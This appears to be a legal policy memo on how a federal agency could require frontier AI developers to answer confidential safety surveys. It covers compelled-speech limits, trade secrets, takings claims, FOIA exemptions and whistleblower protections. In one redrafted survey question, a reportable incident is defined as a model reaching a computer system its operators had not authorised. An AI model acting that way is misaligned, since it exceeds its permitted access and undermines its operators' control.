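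Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. In the extracts printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. But Bernal applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, reasoning that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning later, though not a likelihood. The vagueness argument also failed at this stage, partly because the law listed what a summary must contain. xAI objected that "dataset" was undefined, but it had used the word throughout its own complaint.

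xAI appealed. California told the Ninth Circuit in July that the law requires facts useful to consumers and is "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November. A narrow ruling for xAI would affect only training data summaries. A broad one could undermine the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains, although a lawyer who filed a brief against xAI expects California to win. OpenAI and Anthropic have meanwhile published their summaries without suing, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

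### Whether confidentiality makes a difference

AB 2013 requires developers to make statements to the public, but BIS would keep their answers to the twenty questions confidential. Courts disagree about how much confidentiality helps a demand survive a constitutional challenge.

The best argument for leniency is that a company answering the government confidentially does not have to carry the government's message. People also give the government facts they would rather keep private when they file tax returns, and nobody considers a tax return a speech. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), a federal appeals court used this reasoning against a lawyer who objected to telling the tax authorities which clients had paid large sums in cash, since he only had to inform the government, not spread a message he disagreed with. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the appeals court in Washington,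 D.C. rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to the securities regulator, and stressed that the regulator was the only audience.

The best argument against leniency starts from *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give its attorney general the names of their major donors, in confidence. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it could discourage people from supporting unpopular causes, even if only officials saw the names. The promise of confidentiality reduced that deterrent effect but did not remove it, and California had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the filings online. The state also collected names from tens of thousands of charities every year but rarely used them to start an investigation. The Court required a close fit between the disclosure and an important government interest, and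 California failed to show that fit.

That case was about freedom of association, and disclosing a test score would not scare off donors. But in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit extended the point to compelled speech. Another California law required online businesses to write reports on the risks their products posed to children and give them to the attorney general on request. The court cited the donor case and held that the First Amendment applied even though the reports would stay confidential. It then blocked the requirement under strict scrutiny.

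Confidentiality may even make a demand harder to defend. Bernal used an intermediate test because AB 2013 gives buyers information about a product. A confidential report to BIS wouldn't inform buyers, so a developer could argue that it isn't commercial speech and that strict scrutiny should apply. Most of the largest developers have their headquarters in California, where Ninth Circuit precedent binds trial judges.

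On balance, confidentiality should help with factual questions. If courts applied strict scrutiny whenever an agency asked a company for facts in private, tax forms and accident reports would be in doubt too, and no court has gone nearly that far. *NetChoice* is a much greater threat to questions that ask the company to form an opinion. The donor case also suggests that the official should collect only answers that somebody will use, and should not ask for the names of employees who raised safety concerns or of outside critics who advised the company. Lists of those names would resemble the charities' donor lists.

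### Facts and opinions

*Sokhansanj and Arnold* advise legislators to ask companies for facts instead of judgments, and to avoid making them adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A test score or the date of a break-in is already in the company's files. A company asked how dangerous its model is must decide what counts as danger and then describe its own product in those terms. *Sokhansanj and Arnold* recount that the Ninth Circuit objected in *NetChoice* that businesses had to "opine on" the risk that children would see harmful content.

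A question about a scientific subject can still be open to constitutional challenge. The Ninth Circuit upheld a city's notice about radiation from mobile phones in 2019, but courts have since blocked cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts also disagree about how much current models would help someone make a biological weapon, but they are much less likely to dispute a test result, such as a model answering 61 of 100 questions correctly.

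Some apparently factual questions also require a judgment. A company asked to list its "serious incidents" must decide which ones were serious. The official can instead define an incident by what happened, such as a model reaching a computer system its operators had not authorised it to use.

This is a problem because officials often want the company's opinion most. Its researchers may be worried about a model before any formal test confirms their fears. The *X Corp.* decision suggests a partial solution, because the judges indicated that a law could require companies to disclose content policies they already had. By the same logic, an agency can ask what a developer has already concluded under its own safety policy, since whether the company recorded a conclusion, and what it was, are facts.

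### Two questions, redrafted

Suppose one question in the official's first draft reads "How dangerous is your most capable unreleased model?" It invites a First Amendment challenge, and a company could truthfully answer "not very". A safer version would be:

> List each model that the company had trained but not released to the public as of 1 December 2026, including versions that only employees use. For each, give any risk level the company had assigned it for cyber or biological misuse under its own written safety policy, the date it was assigned and the policy's definition of that level. If there was none, write "none assigned". The company need not make a new assessment to answer.

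The company no longer has to form an opinion or accept the government's idea of danger. Answers from different developers become somewhat harder for the official to compare, since one developer's "high" may be another's "medium", but the definitions help with that. "None assigned" would be a useful answer if the model had been in daily use for months.

Another question in the draft reads "Provide all documents about cyber testing of unreleased models, and send new ones every month." It has the breadth of the tobacco demand and the endless repetition of the Airbnb ordinance. The official could ask instead:

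> For each test of an unreleased model's ability to exploit known software flaws that the company or its contractors completed between 1 June and 30 November 2026, give the model version, the date, the number of tasks, the number completed, and whether the model's safeguards were on. If the company ran the same test on several versions, report only the highest score and the version that achieved it.

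This survey covers six months of one kind of test, and a company can answer it with a spreadsheet. Covering later tests would require another survey, but each new survey would give the companies a new chance to object, which the New York platforms did not have.

The covering letter should name someone at BIS who can narrow a question and give the company, say, ten days to request this. It should also explain how the company can get a court to hear its objection before it faces any penalty. The official should settle this wording before the agency publishes its first PRA notice.

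## Receiving and passing on trade secrets

When developers answer BIS's twenty questions under section 705 of the DPA, their lawyers will probably mark most pages "trade secret". That label does not entitle a company to withhold an answer from BIS, but it limits whom BIS can show the answer to, and the government may have to pay the company if it publishes the answer.

### How much a developer can call a secret

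Under section 1839 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, any kind of business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and the secrecy gives it economic value. State definitions are similar. A company doesn't have to register a trade secret or get anyone's approval, so a claim usually goes untested unless it ends up in court.

Model weights clearly qualify as trade secrets if the company guards them. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) also lists a model's architecture, its system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives it), research ideas and "knowledge of what does not work".

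The twenty questions could cover several such secrets. A developer may have spent months devising a cheap test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack, and a rival that learned the method could skip that work. A rival that knew a developer's training mix, the proportions of code, web pages, scientific papers and other material that a model learns from, would know what to collect. Records of failed experiments would save the rival from repeating them. Hattingh argues that even the fact that a developer is pursuing a capability, or has achieved it, could be a secret. If so, a simple list of unreleased models and their best scores might qualify.

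The requirement of economic value excludes some information that a company would like to hide. A test showing that a model's safeguards fail half the time would embarrass its developer, but avoiding embarrassment does not meet that requirement. The company would need to show that a competitor could use the result, for example by learning which safeguards not to copy. An incident that outsiders have already described is no longer secret, although the company's internal logs may still be secret.

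### Why secrecy does not excuse a refusal

The law gives companies no general privilege to withhold trade secrets from the government, comparable to the one that lets a lawyer refuse to reveal a client's confidences. In *FCC v. Schreiber* (1965), an executive of the entertainment company MCA refused to give the Federal Communications Commission information about its television business unless the agency kept it confidential. A lower court ordered the executive to comply but required the agency to keep the material confidential. The Supreme Court removed that condition because the agency was entitled to decide whether secrecy was justified.

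Federal trade secret law also exempts otherwise lawful activity by federal, state and local government bodies (18 U.S.C. § 1833(a)), so BIS does not steal a trade secret by making a valid demand for it.

A developer can still ask BIS to take precautions, such as storing an answer on an isolated computer or sending someone to read a sensitive test method at the company's office. BIS should usually agree, since it has its own reasons to keep a test for biological weapons capabilities out of ordinary e-mail.

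The mistake may come from laws that require companies to publish information, which often let them withhold trade secrets. California's SB 53, for example, lets frontier developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. That right does not cover confidential answers to a federal survey.

### What the Trade Secrets Act forbids

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18, makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose, "to any extent not authorized by law", what they learn through their work about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations, "style of work" and finances. This list is broader than the definition of a trade secret in section 1839, so the Act may protect information that would not count as a trade secret in a lawsuit between two companies. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and, under the general rules on fines, $100,000, and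 a convicted employee also loses their job.

Prosecutions under the Act are rare. In one of the few that reached an appeals court, *United States v. Wallington* (1989), the defendant was a customs official who had run background checks for a friend. The Act matters more in everyday decisions, because an agency's lawyers will not approve a disclosure until they know which law authorises it.

In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the carmaker sued to stop a defence agency from releasing reports about its workforce. The Supreme Court held that a statute can authorise disclosure under the Trade Secrets Act, as can a regulation if Congress gave the agency power to make binding rules of that kind. An agency's ordinary rules for managing its own files are not enough. The Court also held that a company cannot sue under the Act, but can ask a judge to set aside an agency's unlawful decision to disclose.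 A developer could therefore sue to stop BIS from releasing its answers if it learned of the plan in time.

### Who else may see the answers

Officials can share trade secrets most easily with other federal agencies. Agencies generally treat sharing for official purposes as lawful, and the Trade Secrets Act applies equally to the employees who receive the information. The PRA also encourages sharing. Section 3510 lets one agency give another the answers to a questionnaire where other law permits, and extends any penalties for leaking to the receiving agency's staff. However, if the official avoids clearance by showing that the six companies fall below the PRA's threshold of ten, section 3510 doesn't cover their answers either.

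For a BIS survey, section 705(d) of the DPA is the stricter limit because it requires a finding that secrecy would harm the national defence before any disclosure. BIS could argue that giving the answers to CAISI isn't disclosure, since both are part of Commerce. That argument is weaker for the NSA. The Commerce under secretary can remove the doubt by making the national defence finding, with the NSA named as a recipient, before BIS sends the survey.

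The Trade Secrets Act does not list ordinary contractors among those subject to its penalties. If BIS hires a laboratory to check the developers' test methods, it therefore needs a legal basis for showing the laboratory their answers and a contract that binds the laboratory's staff to secrecy. The Act does not cover state officials either. A federal agency that wants to pass an answer to California's attorney general needs a statute, a valid regulation or the developer's consent, and should check whether the state's public records law would require the answer's release.

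Congress has solved both problems for industrial chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) share companies' confidential data with contractors who need it for their work and with states that agree to protect it. The EPA can also disclose the data where necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk. No equivalent law covers the results of AI safety tests.

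#### Allies

The UK AI Security Institute would be a useful recipient because its staff run similar tests on many of the same models. But the Trade Secrets Act has no general exception for sharing with allies, and a British official who leaked a developer's answer would not be violating the Act. Sharing is straightforward if the developer agrees. The American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024.

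To share information without the developer's agreement, BIS would need a legal basis as clear as the Food and Drug Administration's. That agency's rules let it give a foreign regulator confidential commercial information about a drug if the regulator promises in writing to protect it and shows that it has the legal power to do so. The company must also consent, or the agency must find that sharing serves public health or meets another listed condition. Sharing manufacturing secrets generally requires the company's consent. A similar rule for AI could let CAISI send British testers a model's scores without the developer's consent, but not the training method behind them.

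#### Hospitals

If a developer's answer shows that its model can break widely used hospital software, BIS could often warn the hospitals without revealing much about the model. Hospitals need to know which software is vulnerable and how to protect it, but not the developer's name, the model's score or the prompts that worked. BIS would still need the under secretary's finding or the developer's consent, but a narrow warning is easier to approve and does the company less harm.

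The official can save time by asking for consent in the questionnaire. For each answer, the developer could mark whether BIS may share it with CAISI, the NSA, the UK institute and the operators of affected systems. The developer could also supply a short version of the answer that others may see.

### When disclosure becomes a taking

Even when a law authorises disclosure, the Fifth Amendment may require the government to compensate the trade secret's owner. A trade secret can be property, and publishing it can destroy its value. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), in which a pesticide maker objected to the EPA's use and disclosure of data the company had submitted.

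Companies had to register pesticides with the government before selling them across state lines, and Monsanto had submitted health, safety and environmental data to register its products. Missouri, where the company was based, treated trade secrets as property, and the Court accepted that the Fifth Amendment protected them. It then asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy when it handed the data over. The answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data, because Congress had changed the rules twice.

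| Monsanto submitted the data | The pesticide law at the time | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Did not address disclosure | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Barred the EPA from publishing data marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Let the EPA publish health, safety and environmental data, secret or not | No |

For the earliest data, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act. The Court answered that the Act "is not a guarantee of confidentiality to submitters of data" (quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, 2025). The Act punishes federal employees who disclose without authority, but Congress can later grant that authority. Pesticides were also a matter of great public concern, so a manufacturer should have foreseen that Congress might decide to publish safety data. Justice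 Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on this point because she thought the Act gave companies reason to expect secrecy.

Between 1972 and 1978, the statute explicitly assured companies that the EPA would keep their trade secrets confidential. Monsanto's secrets were already its property under state law, but the assurance gave it good reason to expect confidentiality when it submitted them, so disclosing them could be a taking. After 1978, Monsanto submitted data knowing that the EPA could publish it, in exchange for permission to sell its products.

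The Court let the law stand, although Hattingh describes the decision as striking down part of it. The Constitution forbids taking property without compensation, but Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation afterwards, so the lower court should not have blocked the disclosures. So in an emergency, the risk of a takings claim does not by itself stop an agency from publishing a warning that Congress has authorised.

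#### Applying the case to AI developers

A developer that answers a BIS survey is in a similar position to Monsanto in the middle period, because section 705(d) promises confidentiality. But the promise has an exception that the company knows about when it answers. If the under secretary made the national defence finding and released a result, the government could say that the developer was never promised absolute secrecy.

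The developer could reply that Monsanto chose to submit its data in exchange for a benefit, whereas under section 705 a developer gets no licence for answering, and refusing can lead to prison. This is a serious argument against publishing a whole test method, but a weak one against BIS sharing an answer with another agency that keeps it secret, because competitors learn nothing and the information keeps its value.

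Officials should therefore promise only the confidentiality that the law provides. An e-mail assuring a developer that "nobody outside this office will ever see this" would be inaccurate, and the developer would use it as evidence in any later lawsuit.

Courts disagree about how far to extend *Monsanto*. In 2002, the federal appeals court for New England struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made each cigarette brand's ingredients public. Hattingh points out that the state had never promised secrecy. The court inferred the companies' expectation of secrecy from a long tradition of letting them keep their recipes to themselves.

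The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Stolfi*. An Oregon law requires drug makers to explain large price rises to the state, which may publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The court rejected the industry's claim that every such publication would be a taking. It reasoned that drug makers sell in a heavily regulated market, that Oregon law had long allowed disclosure in the public interest, and that the state might publish only part of a secret, leaving the rest valuable. The industry objected that selling a legal product is not a favour from the state, citing *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as payment for the part of the crop that growers had to surrender. The Ninth Circuit thought drugs were more comparable to pesticides than to raisins.

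The drug makers' trade association, PhRMA (2026), asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, warning that the ruling prevents its members from ever bringing takings claims over their trade secrets. That overstates the ruling, which rejected a challenge to every possible disclosure at once but left companies free to contest a particular one. xAI filed its own brief in March, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for the case, now called *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026).

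### xAI's claim against California

xAI has a direct interest in that dispute because its challenge to AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries, also relies on the Takings Clause. The company called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that the law either appropriates its secrets outright or regulates them so severely that the effect is the same. Hattingh knew of no company that had ever won the first argument over a trade secret.

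The second argument depends partly on what xAI could have expected. The company says it had been operating for a full year before it learned of the proposed law. Hattingh replies that developers could not rely on any tradition of keeping high-level summaries secret, and that a new industry should expect regulation. California's position is weaker on older models, because the law covers releases since January 2022 and a company cannot retroactively choose to stay out of the 2022 market.

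On 4 March 2026, Judge Bernal refused to suspend the law, but he did not decide most of these questions. He found that xAI was "not likely to succeed" on the takings claim "based on the Complaint as pled" (order extracted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026, in *Trade Secrets 2026*). He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had written about AI companies in general and acknowledged that many of them use overlapping data. xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its data-cleaning methods were distinctive (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026).

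Describing a secret in a lawsuit meant to protect it is awkward, but courts can receive the details under seal. xAI could therefore still repair its claim with specific evidence. The day after suing, the company posted a brief summary of its training data, which it said revealed no trade secrets. California can use that summary to argue that companies can comply without revealing trade secrets, unless the state later demands more detail.

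The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Trial court proceedings are paused while the appeal is pending, but AB 2013 remains in force. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, while California says the company still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish, according to Popular AI. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, compares the summary under AB 2013 to an ingredient label and notes that the law does not require datasets, algorithms or source code.

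BIS can apply the lesson of the March order to the twenty questions by asking developers to mark the specific sentences they consider secret and explain how a competitor could use each one. A company that marks every page secret would be making the kind of general claim that failed for xAI, and BIS would know less about which parts most need protecting.

### What redactions leave for the public

AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets. The state laws on catastrophic risk do, and Hattingh argues that such exceptions can make these laws much less effective. In September 2025, bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan would have required developers to publish their safety protocols but let them redact whatever they considered necessary to protect trade secrets. None of the bills set out a procedure for contesting a redaction.

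Some legitimate redactions would still be harmful. Hattingh imagines an efficient new safety test that any competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully remove the whole description, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was any good. Companies would also redact information that only arguably qualifies as a trade secret, because they would rather not publish it and nobody will check.

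The first of Hattingh's two remedies is a public-interest test. A developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to understand a model's catastrophic risks or the company's protections against them. It could still redact details that would endanger security, and a legislature could exempt model weights outright. The second remedy would let the state attorney general contest redactions. The developer would submit its redactions and reasons, the attorney general could challenge them after hearing from the company, and the company would then publish a corrected version. Federal law on hazardous chemicals already works somewhat like this, and also lets members of the public petition for a review.

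Adopting the public-interest test early would also help under *Monsanto*, because developers that submit information under a law with such a test cannot easily claim later that they expected absolute secrecy. A law that protects trade secrets without exception encourages that expectation and makes a stricter law more expensive to adopt.

Oregon's experience suggests that a public-interest test achieves little unless someone applies it. By May 2020, drug makers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, and the total had passed 10,500 by December 2023. The state had not published any of the information claimed as secret. Its lawyer conceded that the lawsuit might have influenced the decisions not to publish, and many of the claims may be valid. But a regulator facing thousands of claims and a hostile industry can easily end up challenging none of them. There are few enough frontier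 AI developers that an attorney general's office could review every important redaction, if it had technical help.

Developers have good reasons to want broad protection. They spend heavily on research that a rival could copy from a few paragraphs, and no court can make a published method secret again. Foreign competitors may be beyond the reach of an American lawsuit. Developers may also write less down, or run fewer tests, if they expect to have to publish the results. An attorney general's staff could easily misjudge which detail gives a company its advantage.

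These are better reasons for limiting publication than for keeping information from government. Hattingh concedes that a confidential report to regulators might satisfy part of the public's interest. A reasonable compromise would give officials the complete document and let the company redact the public version, but allow an official to challenge any redaction that hides a serious risk. BIS already receives the unredacted answers to the twenty questions.

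### What employees may report

An official can also learn about a model from the people who work on it. An employee who reveals a trade secret normally risks a lawsuit or even prosecution, but section 1833(b) of title 18 gives employees, contractors and consultants immunity under federal and state trade secret law in two situations. They may disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". They may also include it in a court filing made under seal.

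The immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law, which excludes much of what an official would want to know. Suppose a researcher finds that an unreleased model gives expert help with a pathogen, and managers decide to keep using it internally. If no law forbids that decision, the immunity probably does not cover a report about the danger. It would not cover a report to the UK institute either, because British officials are not on the list of permitted recipients. It also does not excuse breaking into files or prevent the company from dismissing an employee who makes a report.

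A former xAI engineer sued the company in California in June 2026, claiming that it had fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about the safety and bias of its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which members of both parties introduced in the Senate and House in May 2025, would protect more employees from retaliation. It would cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. It would also cover reports that a company failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger involved no breach of law. A dismissed employee could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract could not waive these rights. Like H.R. 7688, the bills will expire if the current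 Congress does not pass them.

The bills would leave section 1833(b) as it is. A researcher who reported a danger that involved no violation of law would have a remedy for being fired but no express immunity from a trade secret lawsuit. Congress could extend the section's immunity to confidential reports of such dangers. Developers could reasonably ask Congress to limit that immunity to reports made to designated officials who can store the information securely.

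Until then, a compulsory survey gives employees more protection than a voluntary one. If a developer conceals a bad result that BIS has required it to report, an employee who tells BIS is reporting a suspected violation, and the immunity should apply. If the developer omits the same result from its reply to a voluntary letter, it may not have broken any law, and an employee who supplies the result could be sued.

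## Protecting what is received from public release

Anyone can make a FOIA request without giving a reason. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond and can refuse only under one of nine exemptions. A developer that answers the twenty questions can therefore expect a rival, a reporter or a lawyer suing the company to request its answers.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, collects reports of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software. The Washington Post sued the agency to get more of the data, and Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, as The Drive reported. An AI developer could make the same argument about its test results, and it would usually win because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) protects most of what companies tell agencies in confidence.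 Disclosures that FOIA does not control are a greater risk to the developer.

### How Exemption 4 works

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or ...". Its trade secret category is narrower than the criminal code's. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, limits it to plans, formulas, processes and devices used in making a product, according to *Exemption 4*, a guide by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. In 1983 the court refused to treat health and safety data from clinical studies as trade secrets. By the same reasoning, a model's training recipe would qualify, but its score on a hacking test might not. A developer would therefore usually rely on the second category, which has three requirements.

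#### Commercial

Courts interpret "commercial" broadly. Safety reports on nuclear power plants qualified because releasing them could affect the business of the utilities that owned the plants. But the D.C. Circuit considers the information itself, and does not treat it as commercial merely because its release would have commercial consequences. Another court held that aircraft registration numbers were not commercial, even though someone could use them to track a company's jets.

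The score of a product under development would almost certainly qualify as commercial information. Information about staff is less certain to qualify. Kortz, in *Public Money, Private Secrets*, points to a recent Ninth Circuit ruling that surveys of employees' demographics were not inherently commercial. A university laboratory that tests models might also have trouble protecting its information, since the D.C. Circuit once held that a noncommercial scientist's research design was not commercial information.

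#### Obtained from a person

A "person" can be a company but not a federal agency, so Exemption 4 does not cover information that the government generates itself. In a case about the Federal Reserve's emergency loans, a court held that the loan terms were not "obtained from" the borrowing banks, even though the terms revealed something about the banks, because the information did not exist until the Reserve Banks decided to lend. Someone seeking the results of CAISI's own tests could argue that a model's score likewise did not exist until CAISI ran the test.

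The developer's best answer comes from *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a case about the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the plane after two crashes killed 346 people. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, asked for the documents the FAA had relied on when it let the modified plane fly again. The FAA found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them, including some of its own comments on Boeing's submissions. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the agency because the comments would have revealed technical data that Boeing had supplied (Tatel, 2023).

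A CAISI report that describes a developer's safeguards or training methods would get the same protection. A bare score is harder to classify, because the developer supplied the model but not the score, and may not have known it. A separate federal law on joint research lets a government laboratory withhold the results of a cooperative agreement from FOIA release for up to five years, if the results would have been confidential had the company supplied them. CAISI could use that law if its testing agreements qualify.

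#### Confidential

For 45 years, the requirement that information be confidential gave people seeking records their best chance of getting them. The D.C. Circuit held in *National Parks* (1974) that information was confidential only if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in the future, or cause the company substantial competitive harm. In *Critical Mass* (1992), the court kept that test for information that companies had to provide and adopted one that was easier for companies to meet for information they volunteered. It protected safety reports that an institute set up by nuclear utilities had given the nuclear regulator on condition that they stay private, because the institute did not customarily release them to the public. Under this rule, an AI developer's answers to a voluntary request would have been better protected from release than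 its answers to a compulsory survey.

The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, wanted to know how much each shop received from the food stamp programme. The Agriculture Department had long promised shops to keep the figures private. The Court held, by six votes to three, that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the other three justices, would also have required some "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests.

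The Supreme Court did not decide whether an assurance of confidentiality is necessary, and the D.C. Circuit has since declined to do so. Under 2019 Justice Department guidance, information can be confidential without an assurance, unless the agency had indicated that it would publish the information. In the Boeing case, both sides accepted that a company loses protection if the agency tells it explicitly that the information will become public. The FAA's general promises of "transparency" were not explicit enough, and neither was a promise by Boeing's chief executive of "the most open book the world has ever seen".

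Under *Argus Leader*, Exemption 4 protects information that developers provide in a compulsory survey nearly as well as information they provide in response to a voluntary letter. A promise of confidential treatment in the official's covering letter also carries legal weight, because the Court left open whether the exemption requires one. Kortz objects that a company and an agency can now keep information from the public simply by agreeing to keep it secret.

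### Whether release would do harm

Congress had already added a different safeguard in 2016, but it did not apply in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper had made its request earlier. An agency may now use an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure.

Courts disagree about what that interest is. A federal judge in California held that Exemption 4 protects confidentiality itself. On that reading, the 2016 test adds almost nothing, since releasing a secret always ends its secrecy. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, rejected that reading in *Seife v. FDA* (2022) and held that the exemption protects the company's commercial or financial interests. The agency did not have to measure the loss, because it was enough that competitors would benefit from seeing the information.

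An agency could try to avoid the test by arguing that the Trade Secrets Act already prohibits disclosure. That argument is rather circular, because the Act allows any disclosure that the law authorises, including one that FOIA requires.

The Tesla case shows that the test can protect some parts of a file and not others. A federal judge in Washington decided part of the case in 2026, according to *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), by the legal news service Mealey's. The judge let NHTSA withhold the hardware and software versions involved in each crash, and written accounts of what happened, because competitors could use them. But the judge found that NHTSA had not shown that harm would follow from releasing data on the "operational design domain", the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work.

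The nearest equivalent in an AI incident report might be a statement of where a model was running and which tools it could use. In courts that follow *Seife*, BIS could not withhold such a statement just because the developer called it sensitive.

Even when part of a document is exempt, the agency must release any other part it can reasonably separate. Boeing persuaded the FAA that almost nothing in Boeing's files was separable. A Boeing employee testified that even the tables of contents offered "a roadmap" to the company's methods. The D.C. Circuit accepted the FAA's explanation, partly because the agency had rejected some of Boeing's objections and released the material they covered.

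### Notice and a chance to object

A developer would normally learn of a request for its records before BIS released anything. Executive Order 12600 (1987) directs agencies to notify a company when someone requests records that arguably fall under Exemption 4 and that the agency may have to release. The company then has a reasonable time to object to the release of particular passages and explain why. This process can make the agency miss its 20-day deadline.

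Companies usually prepare by marking their documents. In December 2025, for example, Tesla asked NHTSA to protect marked material in a submission about 22 incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). If developers mark the sentences they consider secret in their answers to the twenty questions, BIS can use those marks when handling a FOIA request.

If BIS decides to release a passage anyway, the company can file a "reverse FOIA" suit to stop it, as Chrysler did. *Chrysler v. Brown* established that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to, so the company usually has to argue that the release would violate the Trade Secrets Act. The judge reviews the agency's reasons and the file it had when it made the decision, and may refuse to consider arguments that the company did not raise with the agency, so a developer that ignores the notice weakens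 its later lawsuit.

### Other statutes that require secrecy

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute requires an agency to keep secret. The statute must either leave the agency no choice about withholding them or set particular criteria for doing so. The Justice Department keeps a list of statutes that courts have accepted and marks with asterisks those on which courts have disagreed.

Section 705(d) of the DPA, which protects BIS survey answers, probably qualifies under Exemption 3, because it covers a defined kind of information and states the one ground on which an official may release it. If so, BIS could withhold an answer without showing that it was commercial. BIS also would not have to show that release would cause harm, because the 2016 test does not apply to Exemption 3. This is another advantage of a survey over a voluntary letter. If Congress let section 705 lapse, a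 requester could argue that the secrecy clause had lapsed with it. BIS would then have to rely on Exemption 4, which would still protect most of the answers.

#### Protected critical infrastructure information

A developer could get similar protection for some voluntary answers through a Department of Homeland Security programme. Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, a company can give the department nonpublic information about threats to, or weaknesses in, systems such as hospitals and power grids. The company must ask for protection when it submits the information and certify that it is not customarily public. Information that the department accepts is exempt from FOIA and from state public records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, no agency or private party may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. A federal employee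 who leaks it can go to prison for up to a year.

The programme would suit a developer that found its model could break widely used hospital software. It would be less suitable for the full set of twenty questions. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, for example, has no obvious connection to a particular piece of infrastructure. Answers to a BIS survey are ruled out because an agency cannot treat information as voluntary if it has used a legal power to demand it. A letter sent only to BIS gets no protection either, because the company has to submit the information to Homeland Security, directly or through an arrangement that the department recognises.

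The official could still offer this route for one or two questions about vulnerable systems. The protection covers the company's submission but does not stop the government from using facts it obtains independently.

### The suit over the pre-release framework

The most prominent FOIA dispute about frontier AI concerns the government's own rules. On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarianism, asked four agencies for the text of the August framework for reviewing models before release, the names of the participating companies and the framework's legal basis. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the government set up in July to coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities.

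The agencies were slow to respond. El-Mallawany told the court (*Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*, 2026) that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied that it would need more than 20 days. BIS and the Treasury did not acknowledge the request. The Office of Science and Technology Policy refused to open an attachment and asked for the text to be pasted into an e-mail.

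Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) described the framework as part of "a secret de facto regulatory regime" and asked the court to order the release of all non-exempt records by 30 September, but did not ask for classified benchmarks. It argued that the request was urgent because new models were passing through the review every few weeks, so details of how it worked would soon be out of date. It added that Congress was deciding whether to renew the liability protections on which GOLD EAGLE relied, and that independent testers studying the Hugging Face break-in could not tell whether the government's review checked for the same failure.

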